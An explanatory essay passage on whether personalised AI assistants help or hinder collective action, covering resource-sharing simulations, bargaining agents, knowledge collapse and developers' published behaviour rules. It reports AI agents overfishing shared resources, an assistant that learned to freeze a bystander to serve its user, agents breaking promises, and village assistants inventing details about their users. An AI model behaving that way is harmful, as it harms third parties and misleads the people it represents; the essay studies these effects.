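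Researchers have put language models in similar situations to see how they behave without human help. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five characters controlled by language models share a resource, such as a lake of fish, for up to 12 simulated months. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. If each character takes 10 tons a month, the fish can last forever. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, which is less than the 60 tons they would need for the third month's catch.

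Most of the models tested emptied the shared resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Overfishing increased when the agents couldn't talk to each other. The models did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. This suggests that an assistant's instructions can considerably affect whether it cooperates, which is encouraging for users who want theirs to cooperate.

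Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason before answering could be worse at cooperating. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play a game much like the one with the tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while its reasoning model o1 contributed 20%. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let models spend their own resources to punish players who gave too little or reward those who gave. Some ordinary models sustained high levels of cooperation, but reasoning models such as o1 struggled to do so.

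A reasoning model may simply be better at working out that a token returns only 0.3 to its giver. All these models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently. The tested models also played for themselves and did not have to represent a user's values, so the experiments test default behavior. A good steerable assistant would depart from that default if its user wanted it to.

### Harm to people outside the conversation

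An assistant can also make life harder for people who aren't pooling contributions with its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps booking the best meeting rooms, so other employees struggle to arrange their own work. The assistant's goal doesn't take their difficulties into account, so it obstructs them without trying to.

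The researchers tested this in a simulation on a grid of five squares by five. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal, and a new goal appears whenever they succeed. Boxes and walls block some squares, and an assistant that has learned to help only the user can move the boxes. The researchers measured each person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions influence where they end up:

$$E = I(A; S)$$

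Here *A* is the person's actions, *S* is their position three steps later, and *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a simplified example, if a bystander picks one of four moves at random and each leads to a different square, the actions carry 2 bits of information about the outcome. If boxes keep the bystander on the same square whichever move they pick, the actions carry none.

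An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over the whole episode than they would with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows the percentage of the 100 layouts in each row where this happened. One version of the assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment, which amounts to keeping the user's options open. The other inferred the user's current goal and helped them reach it.

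| What the assistant could do | Aimed to keep the user's options open | Aimed at the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective mattered little when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, but it mattered a lot when the assistant could do more. An assistant pursuing the user's goal learned to freeze the bystander whenever the two people came close. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with its task. The assistant could also cause harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, and the assistant never learned to move the box.

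By the paper's definition, any loss of empowerment counts, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders might be expected to score about 50%. Several of the results are close to that, and the 96% is by far the clearest evidence of harm. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes freeze the bystander, which makes a more purposeful assistant look better by comparison and may partly explain the 27%.

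In a further test, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The test used 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of them, and there was no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals when the assistant moved from direct towards social alignment, and somebody has to decide how much of this loss a user should bear.

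The simulated bystander never changed its behaviour, whereas people in a real office would complain about the meeting rooms or get assistants of their own. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can reduce other people's control without anyone intending it, and that the size of the reduction depends on the assistant's goal. Steering it towards a narrow goal may be worse for everyone else than asking it to keep the user's options open.

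### When advice replaces learning

General knowledge is also a shared resource that people can fail to maintain. A resident who studies their own tap water learns which filter suits their pipes, and also something about the river that would be useful to everyone. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when an assistant provides the personal knowledge without the general knowledge.

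In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as one's symptoms. Effort put into learning produces both. People choose how much effort to make based on how it helps their own decisions, and each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect that choice. This is a free-rider problem, and people learn too little even before AI arrives.

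General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it. If *X* is its precision in one period, *L* is what people's learning adds, and *σ*² is how much the world changes between periods, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + L} + \sigma^2$$

Suppose *X* is 5, *L* is 5 and *σ*² is 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so *X* stays at 5. Now suppose an assistant gives people such good advice about their own situations that they learn less, and *L* falls to 2. In the next period, *X* is about 4.1. If *L* then stayed at 2, *X* would eventually settle at about 3.6, so people would lose some general knowledge but keep a good deal of it.

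Knowledge collapses only if learning keeps falling as knowledge falls. This can happen because people who understand less about the world in general gain less from knowing their own situation, so they have less reason to study it. Whether the decline feeds on itself depends on how strongly people respond to changes in the reward for effort. Acemoglu and colleagues show that collapse can become a trap if the elasticity of effort is above 4. At exactly 4, a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort cuts effort by about 34%.

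When the elasticity is above 4 and the assistant isn't too accurate, there are two stable outcomes. A society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it, while one that starts below a threshold gradually loses it all. As with Granovetter's crowd, the same people can end up with very different outcomes. More accurate personal advice raises the threshold, and beyond a critical accuracy, society loses all its general knowledge regardless of how much it starts with. When the elasticity is below 4, this collapse doesn't happen, though more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge.

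More accurate advice makes people better off in the long run up to a critical accuracy, and worse off beyond it. Better sharing of what people learn always helps. Larger communities have a higher critical accuracy, but once a community is very large, a tenfold increase in size raises it by only a fixed amount.

The collapse depends on several assumptions, some of them open to serious doubt. The model treats knowledge of one's own situation as worthless without general knowledge. That makes sense for a doctor who sees symptoms but doesn't understand the disease, but less so for someone whose assistant names the right filter. The assistant's advice already contains the general knowledge, so the person can benefit without learning any chemistry.

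The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, as it can when a computer can check a mathematical proof, the stock no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level. They also let AI improve the sharing of human knowledge. If sharing improves slowly enough relative to the loss of effort, general knowledge still disappears as the assistant's accuracy increases without limit.

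Another assumption is that learning for oneself and learning for everyone rise and fall together. If halving people's effort reduced their contribution to general knowledge by only about 29%, for example, the trap would require an elasticity above 8. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply, and criticises summaries for often leaving this out. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as purely theoretical and don't estimate the elasticity from data.

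Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical and that its generations never overlap. Real societies have older people who teach younger ones, and people who study a subject because they love it. Such people would probably keep learning even if an assistant gave them excellent advice, which would make a collapse less likely.

Some evidence suggests that the first step of the process is already happening. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that people ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, because they turn to AI for help. Other research found that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) calls such evidence suggestive. A forum can lose many repetitive questions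 without losing much knowledge, so a fall in activity doesn't by itself show that people understand less.

The same summary describes a possible policy of suspending personal AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting how accurate that advice can be. This would deliberately give people worse advice, perhaps including medical advice, to benefit later generations. A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), points to a less painful possibility. In its model, AI systems that pool information about a particular place or topic reliably improve learning, while replacing them with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. A system built on one town's water tests might therefore be worth having alongside a general assistant.

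The collapse model covers advice fitted to people's circumstances, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's planning horizon, rather than to their values. Its example closest to a value is the investor's tolerance for risk. People in the model stop learning because the advice is accurate, so they would also stop if the assistant had no settings but knew enough about each of them.

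## Whether assistants that negotiate can do the coordinating

So far, the assistants in the river town have only given advice, but they could also act. If each resident's assistant could contact the others, find out who wants a clean river, agree on who pays what and collect the money, the town might not need a meeting or a newspaper. This is the most serious objection to the argument that steerable assistants divide the public, because even if people stopped following the same news, they could still act together.

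The fullest version is Séb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks people fail to cooperate mainly because of transaction costs, the costs of finding the right people, negotiating with them and enforcing what they agree, and that capable assistants could reduce these from thousands of dollars to pennies. In one of his examples, the parent of a child with asthma has an assistant that charges delivery trucks for entering the street. A truck's software either pays or picks another route, while a neighbour on her way to hospital to give birth pays nothing. In another, the assistants of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution from a factory.

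In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) give a more cautious version of this argument. They expect assistants to greatly reduce the costs of searching, bargaining and monitoring, but leave open whether people will be better off overall. In a research programme for the British agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that these costs are already collapsing because of AI.

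### Coase's theorem

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little time, effort or money. The usual view before him, which he attributed to Arthur Pigou, was that governments should correct such problems with taxes or subsidies.

Suppose Dev values his evening drumming at $60, and it costs his neighbour Lena $100 in lost sleep. If Lena has a right to quiet, Dev would have to pay her at least $100 to play, so he stops. If Dev has a right to play, Lena can pay him $80 to stop, which leaves each of them $20 better off. The drumming stops in both cases, and the legal right only affects whether Lena pays Dev. But if Dev has the right to play and reaching an agreement costs $50 in time and legal fees, more than the $40 they would gain together, he keeps drumming. An assistant that cut the cost to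 $1 would make the deal worthwhile.

This works only if it's clear who has which right, bargaining takes little time, effort or money, both sides know enough to recognise a good deal, and each can hold the other to it. For the outcome to be the same whoever has the right, people's willingness to pay must also not depend on their wealth. Lists of the conditions vary, partly because Coase never stated the theorem exactly, as *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) points out.

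### A pledge that binds only if others pledge

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough other people make it too. Suppose an independent test of the river and a lawyer's letter cost $15,000. A resident tells their assistant to pledge $50 if at least 299 others do the same. The assistants pass the offer to each other, and a program that they all trust counts the pledges. Nobody pays unless it counts at least 300, in which case it collects the money and hires the laboratory. This takes no public announcement, and no resident needs to know what the neighbours have heard.

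The contract removes the risk of acting alone. In the earlier example, Maya gained 10 from going to the council if Omar went too and lost 20 if she went by herself, so she needed to be at least two-thirds sure of him. If she makes a conditional pledge instead, and Omar pledges with probability *q*, she can expect

$$10q + 0(1-q) = 10q$$

which is never negative. She can safely pledge even if she thinks Omar probably won't. This is a good answer to the lack of common knowledge, at least when software can carry out what people have agreed. If Maya and Omar still have to turn up in person, each needs to trust that the other received notice that the pledge had become binding.

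Free-riding is harder to fix this way. If 700 residents want the inspection and only 300 need to pay, each may hope to be among the 400 who don't. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that if the total falls short, the organiser should pay a bonus to everyone who pledged. People then have a reason to pledge even to a campaign they expect to fail, but somebody has to fund the bonus.

In June 2026 the organisers of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in California, tried something close to this by offering participants personal assistants. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* names Krier's essay as one of the inspirations. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports the results. Users told the 239 assistants about 505 things they wanted, such as finding a collaborator or selling a spare bottle of milk. The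 system found 9,688 possible connections and suggested 572 of them to people. The people involved accepted 147 of these and began chatting.

These were mostly introductions, which need far fewer people than a campaign. The closest case to the river was a participant who wanted to organise a trip to the coast in shared cars. The participant's assistant found interest through private chats with other people's assistants. But a person who heard about the trip that way still gathered the group publicly, by creating it and posting it in the village's wider chat. Conditional pledges, such as hosting a dinner if six people would come, remained a suggestion for the future.

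### How well assistants know what their users want

An assistant can't bargain well for someone whose wishes it has misunderstood. According to Shahidi and colleagues, the user may be unable to state all their preferences, or the assistant may misread the ones they do state. The difficulty grows with the number of things the user cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things.

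For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each model had a $100 budget, and its only information about its user came from an interview of less than ten minutes. In the version of the market that counted, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants generally rated the deals as fair. One model correctly inferred its user's taste but had no information about what they already owned, and it bought them a snowboard identical to the one they had.

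Assistants in the village also made up personal details about their users and credited them with ideas they had never had. Such mistakes are easy to correct when they concern dinner plans, but they matter more when an assistant tells a factory how much pollution its user will accept. Few people have ever had to put a price on a river, although most can say what they would pay for a used bicycle.

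### Why people have reasons to misstate what they want

Even assistants that understood their users perfectly could fail to reach deals that would benefit both sides. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a deal is worth to them, and who can't be sure in advance that there is anything to gain. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody else subsidises them. Each side has a reason to exaggerate, so some good deals fail.

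Suppose Dev has the right to play. His minimum price for stopping, *c*, and the most Lena would pay, *v*, could each be anything from $0 to $100 with equal likelihood, and neither knows the other's number. Each submits a figure in secret. If Lena's offer is at least as high as Dev's demand, they split the difference. A standard solution to this game has them submit

$$\text{demand} = \tfrac{2}{3}c + 25, \qquad \text{offer} = \tfrac{2}{3}v + 8.33$$

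With the original numbers, Dev demands $65, Lena offers $75, and she pays him $70. But if quiet were worth only $80 to Lena, she would offer about $61.67 and the deal would fail, even though it would have made them $20 better off in total. With these strategies, they agree only when *v* is at least $25 more than *c*, so they make about 56% of the worthwhile deals and get 84% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure of this kind gets more of the gains on average.

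Faster assistants don't change this, because Dev and Lena lose the deal by exaggerating, not because talking takes too much time or effort. They would do better if their assistants always revealed the true numbers. But a user who knew this might give the assistant a false number. Shahidi and colleagues themselves expect assistants to withhold some information to get their users better prices.

Krier proposes bargaining clubs to deal with residents who hold out for absurd sums. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept for, say, an ugly building next door, and software turns the entries into a single offer to the developer. He argues that homeowners do best by answering honestly, because everyone gets the same price and exaggerating only risks losing the deal, but a homeowner can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose nine homeowners would accept $5,000, the tenth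 would accept $8,000, and all must agree. The common price is then $8,000 each, or $80,000 in total. If the tenth claims to need $9,500, a developer willing to spend $100,000 still accepts, and the tenth gets $1,500 more. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim, which would discourage this, but somebody would then need the power to tax, so the club would no longer be purely voluntary.

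Large groups can make the problem worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when people must all agree to fund a shared good, the chance that they will can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if the good is clearly worth its cost. What each person says the good is worth to them hardly affects whether the project goes ahead, but it does affect what they pay. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) design payments that don't require anyone to disclose private information. The payments depend on how far someone's behaviour differs from the average and on results that everyone can observe. However, this scheme is designed for regulation rather than for bargaining between people.

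Language models have done fairly well at closing deals under these conditions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested them on bargaining over supply contracts with private information. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took about three rounds, while perfectly rational bargainers would need 1.25. After accounting for losses from delay, the models kept only 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainers. How much this matters depends on how long a round takes. In the village, the median negotiation behind an accepted introduction lasted 4.9 seconds, but a median of 20 hours passed before both people had said yes.

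### Money and better models

Anthropic also used Project Deal to test whether a stronger model gets its user a better price. It ran four copies of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the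 results Haiku got them.

Steering made less difference than the choice of model. Some employees told their assistants to be friendly and others to bargain hard, but hard bargaining had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for those employees' higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gaps might be larger between strangers. A resident whose free assistant negotiates with the plant's expensive one could get a much worse deal and not find out.

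Other experiments suggest that many models have bargained too poorly to exploit an advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this to get better deals, and that opening offers largely decided the result. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and deals tended to end at one edge of the range acceptable to both sides. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that agents based on GPT-4o could match people's total gains, but did so by making concessions where people insisted on fairness. These weaknesses currently protect some users and expose others, and better models may not have them.

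Differences in wealth would remain even if everyone had the same model. Suppose the plant has the right to pollute, and cleaning up its discharge would cost $300,000. A thousand residents who can each spare $500 could pay for the clean-up, but a thousand who can each spare only $100 could not, even though the pollution makes them just as ill. Krier accepts that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute only because the farmer needs cash. He suggests public vouchers for assistants, and deciding questions such as the character of a neighbourhood by equal votes instead of payments. These would help, but the town would first have to decide which questions to put to a vote.

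### Agreements among thousands

How assistants write down their promises affects whether they keep them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play a board game in which each player needed coloured chips to cross the squares. Players could promise to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises when it was time to pay, and together earned 77% of the maximum score. When they could first negotiate a contract that software enforced, they earned 89%.

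On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with contracts in code, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted at each turn. The players seem to have relied too much on the ordinary-language contracts, and they proposed fewer of the extra trades they still needed. On boards where one player was stronger, the contracts in code mainly helped the weaker one, whose score rose by 68%. But contracts for sharing points were often lopsided, and on 39% of these boards only one player received anything from the other.

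The game had only two players, and a town has many more. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent in a group one good and assigned it a different one to obtain. Bartering in pairs worked in small groups, but the success rate fell below 50% by 8 to 12 agents. Adding a central planner or letting agents issue IOUs helped only slightly. With an exchange that used money, every agent got its assigned good. The number of possible pairs helps explain why barter worked less well in larger groups. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500, so a large group needs a central place to trade. Someone has to build it, and the agents didn't invent money for themselves.

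A river cleanup is harder to arrange than a swap of goods because nobody can keep the clean river from residents who haven't paid. If a contract requires all 1,000 residents to sign, the last one can demand a special payment, but if it requires only 900, the free-rider problem returns. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) similarly concludes that companies that harm each other by automating too much can't sustain an agreement that includes all of them. It notes that Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down in large groups.

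Software can enforce a contract by holding the money in advance, but it can't inspect a pipe or make a company stop discharging waste. Krier therefore keeps the courts and the state in his scheme. He also accepts, crediting the economist Daron Acemoglu, that nobody can hold a government to a bargain it later decides to break. Krier hopes that public records and automatic audits would make breaking a bargain politically damaging, but that would require enough people to notice the same broken promise at the same time.

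### What agents could do to and for democracy

Bargaining starts from what people already want. If a swimmer has bought a pool pass, their assistant may accurately report that they would pay very little for a clean river. Arguing for an hour with the parent of a sick child might change the swimmer's mind, but a negotiation between their assistants would not, unless the assistants relayed the argument to their users.

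This kind of argument is central to the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's account of AI agents and democracy. They identify several dangers without trying to predict the overall effect of agents. Agents could replace much office work and so increase the inequality that helps anti-democratic leaders win elections. If people did everything online through a few companies' agents, those companies would gain power over their users that voters hardly control. A president could replace officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse improper orders, with obedient agents. An AI companion could manipulate people more effectively than any advertisement, because trust makes people easier to sway.

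Agents could also defend people. Lazar and Cuéllar imagine one that filters what its user reads according to the user's considered aims, warns of manipulation, and limits the data platforms can collect. A community group without staff could use agents to consult its members, form coalitions and pressure a company. They recall Oscar Wilde's complaint that socialism takes too many evenings, and think agents could do some of that work.

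But they don't think people should delegate all of it. Including someone in a decision means dealing with that person, and an agent that speaks for them is a poor substitute. People also come to see each other's interests by working out together what to do, so an agent that only finds the overlap between their existing wishes leaves out the valuable part. And to accept a group's decision, the people who lose out need to understand how the group reached it, which is difficult if it came from a system nobody can follow.

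Residents of the village created 82 AI personas, each with written values, to judge 35 proposals for a community fund on their behalf. In each of ten rounds, the participating personas estimated how much good different amounts of money would do, and a program combined the estimates to spend $1,000. The funded projects included a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another disagreed with one of their persona's votes. No owner confirmed the final allocation before it went on record. Cosmos Institute concedes that people could gain representation this way while reading fewer proposals and hearing fewer opposing arguments.

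Someone who only wants the river clean might reasonably not care about any of this. Many people find meetings tedious, and those who attend aren't always typical of the town. The point about losers is harder to dismiss. If the plant closes because a program weighed 1,000 profiles, the workers who lose their jobs have little reason to think the decision was fair.

### Joint action without a shared public

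The objection succeeds for a fairly large class of projects, such as sharing cars, ordering filters in bulk and paying for a water test. In these projects, people already know what they want, can easily check the terms, and can back a pledge with money or some definite act, so assistants could bring them together without any shared news. Residents who follow entirely different news might even do more of these things than they do now, since few people have the time to collect 300 pledges. The third premise of the argument, that steered assistants lead people to begin fewer joint actions, is therefore too pessimistic about such cases.

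Assistants might also help residents discover that they share a problem. If several assistants compared what their users had told them, they could notice that the people with rashes had all swum below the plant. But the users would have to let their assistants share medical details with strangers' assistants, and something would have to prompt the comparison. A resident who asked only for a dermatologist may also never have mentioned swimming.

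Pressure on officials is harder to arrange privately, because it depends partly on visible effort. Shahidi and colleagues note that when AI makes it easy to apply for jobs, employers receive too many applications and learn less from each one. Similarly, a council may take 700 letters written by assistants less seriously than 100 people who gave up an evening to attend a meeting.

Decisions that bind people who never agreed to them need a public most of all. Before the residents can bargain with the plant, someone has to settle whether the plant has a right to pollute the river or the residents have a right to clean water. Krier himself leaves that question to democratic politics. The town could pay for its water test through private pledges, but the anglers, the parents and the plant's workers would still have to argue with each other about the results.

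## Designs that personalise and still support coordination

The residents need some shared facts, and some idea of what the others have heard, before they can argue usefully about their river. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to provide these while letting people keep their own assistants. Some restrict what an assistant may adapt to its user. Some show users how the answers they get differ from other people's. Others use AI to help people who disagree talk to each other and write statements together.

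### Limits on what an assistant may adapt

The most direct way to reduce content divergence is to keep part of every answer the same. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed doing this in three tiers. In the first, the model's provider blocks illegal material, such as terrorist content. In the second, the provider, or another company that builds an app on the model, adds its own rules. In the third, users set their preferences. No tier can override an earlier one.

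The rules can require behaviour as well as ban it. For example, a company could require its assistant to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis. A supporter and an opponent would then see much the same material however they had steered their assistants, and neither could get an answer that argued only their side. Kirk and colleagues proposed this framework without testing it, and left open how companies should decide which rules belong in the second tier.

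Gârbacea sorts an assistant's behaviours by whom they affect. Tone, length and technical level mainly affect the user, so the user should choose them. Factual accuracy and information that people need for their safety should be the same for everyone. On value-laden topics, the assistant may adapt to the user only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has inferred about them.

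Gârbacea also counts emphasis among the things that mainly affect the user, but in the river town it also affects whether anyone else gets a clean river. One assistant might emphasise kitchen filters and another the council's next meeting, and both may be accurate. Limits that cover only facts would therefore do little to protect the shared agenda.

Another of her proposals is a diversity constraint. The assistant still looks for the answer *y* that its user would like best, but only among answers with enough variety:

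$$\max_y \; R^u(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y) \ge d$$

Here *R* is the user's judgement of the answer, *D* measures how varied its viewpoints are, and *d* is a minimum that somebody has to set. She argues that many users would accept this, since they don't want to live in a filter bubble even if they enjoy answers that agree with them.

Variety within each answer doesn't guarantee overlap between answers, though. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about the river and each answer has room for four. If two neighbours' assistants choose independently and at random, the neighbours will have 1.6 facts in common on average (4 × 4 ÷ 10). If the developer fixes two of the four for everyone, they will have 2.5 in common. Each user gives up half of a tailored answer for about one more shared fact, which seems a poor trade unless the developer also announces which two facts it has fixed, so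 that each neighbour knows something definite about what the other has heard.

### The developers' current rules

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish limits of this kind. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, gives every rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level of the rule | What can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's own system messages |
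| Developer | Explicit instructions from a company building on the model |
| User | Explicit instructions from the user or such a company |
| Guideline | Also hints, such as context or the user's history |

In ChatGPT, personalisation may change guidelines but not rules that rank above them. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate cancels the guideline against swearing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 Model Spec, lists taking an objective point of view as a user-level default, which ranks above a guideline. If it still has that level, a stored memory that someone is a Republican shouldn't make ChatGPT's answers more Republican, but a Republican who explicitly asks for a one-sided case can have one. The rule thus lets people steer the assistant while limiting how it uses their profiles.

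OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Timoneda's audit suggests one example, in which GPT-5.5's position on abortion varied with the politics users had mentioned, although they hadn't asked for a slanted answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a revision in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That could reduce the effect of loaded questions if the models follow it.

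The October 2025 version also added a root-level section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI wrote it mainly with loneliness and relationships in mind, but a similar rule could have an assistant mention the public meeting when it recommends a water filter. This would address joint action directly, though it would add one sentence the user didn't ask for.

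Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses that use Claude can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within the limits the business sets. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral terms and not volunteer opinions, but it should still plainly state facts that are well established by evidence. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and publishes it partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended.

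Anthropic also puts instructions about even-handedness in Claude's system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with each conversation, but concedes that this isn't foolproof. Because the rules are published, outsiders can at least call it a failure when Claude breaks them. In Timoneda's audit, for example, Claude took a position on abortion more readily with strong conservatives than with other users.

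### Telling users how their answers differ

Disclosure leaves the differences in place but helps people find out about them, so users give up very little control. The simplest kind is a label stating that the assistant has personalised an answer. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, calling for companies to disclose the goal behind each mode of an assistant, such as immediate satisfaction or long-term outcomes. They also want companies to check, after each major update, which groups of users an assistant tends to affirm and which it tends to challenge.

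A label would warn Maya that Omar may have received a different answer, but she still wouldn't know what it was. An assistant could also show her the standard answer it would have given a stranger, next to her personalised one. If the standard answer mentions a court case against the plant and hers doesn't, she can see what personalisation left out. If everyone in town can see the same standard answer, they also have a common text to discuss. The standard answer isn't neutral, however, since audits found that most models lean left when they know nothing about the user.

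The assistant could also report what other people asked and were told, which comes closest to supplying common knowledge. A notice might read "about 300 people in your town asked about the river this week". Nobody needs to reveal who asked. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method in 1965 that would work here. Each of the 1,000 assistants flips a virtual coin. On heads, it reports truthfully whether its user asked about the river. On tails, it flips again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. About 250 reports will be "yes" by chance alone, so if *Y* is the number of "yes" reports, the number of people who asked is roughly

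$$T \approx 2\,(Y - 250)$$

If 400 assistants report "yes", an estimated 300 residents asked. The estimate will usually be within about 55 of the true number, but any single "yes" could be the result of a coin flip.

Counts like this can change what people pay attention to. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became more popular, but it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Showing residents each other's questions might therefore help them settle on a shared agenda, though perhaps around whichever problem got early attention. A low count could also discourage people. If only 12 residents have asked about the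 river, seeing that number may persuade the next one to buy a filter and not pursue the issue further.

### Assistants that consider the other people in the conversation

Clay Shirky, who works on AI in education at New York University, argued in The UnPopulist's panel discussion *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* that technology companies tend to design tools for individuals and underestimate what happens when groups start using them. He expects AI tools for groups to come next. One approach is relational personalisation, in which an assistant considers both its user and the people the user is addressing.

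*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) tested whether this affects whom people choose to talk to. In the main experiment, 557 Americans took part in 60 online sessions, typically of about nine people. For each session, the researchers picked the political topic on which participants' opinions were most evenly spread. In each of four rounds, participants discussed the topic in groups of three or four for three minutes, then could stay, join another group or start a new one.

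The researchers randomly assigned 20 sessions to each of three conditions. In one, participants wrote without help. In the other two, GPT-4o suggested messages that they could send, edit or ignore. The researchers gave the individual assistant only its user's position and instructed it to reinforce that position, "even if it is divisive". They also gave the relational assistant the other group members' positions, and instructed it to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying true to its user's view. On immigration, for example, it might suggest a message that put children's safety first but added that supporting migrants can enrich a community.

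Huq and colleagues measured segregation by how strongly the opinions of people in the same group correlate. The score is 1 if two supporters of a policy are in one chat room and two equally firm opponents are in another, and −1 if each room has one supporter and one opponent. With the relational assistant, the score fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds, a significant improvement on sessions without AI. With the individual assistant, it didn't differ significantly from those sessions.

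However, the average opinions of different groups moved apart faster with the individual assistant than in sessions without AI. This is some of the most direct evidence that serving each user separately can divide people who are free to choose their company. But many users would not go as far as the instruction to be firm even if this caused division, so an ordinary assistant might have a smaller effect.

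The relational assistant changed which groups people moved to, apparently without changing their minds. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position at any point, and people switched groups about as often in every condition. Tone may explain why they moved to different groups. Without AI, people wrote less positively the more they disagreed with their group, and the relational assistant largely prevented this. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed afterwards, though this is only a correlation.

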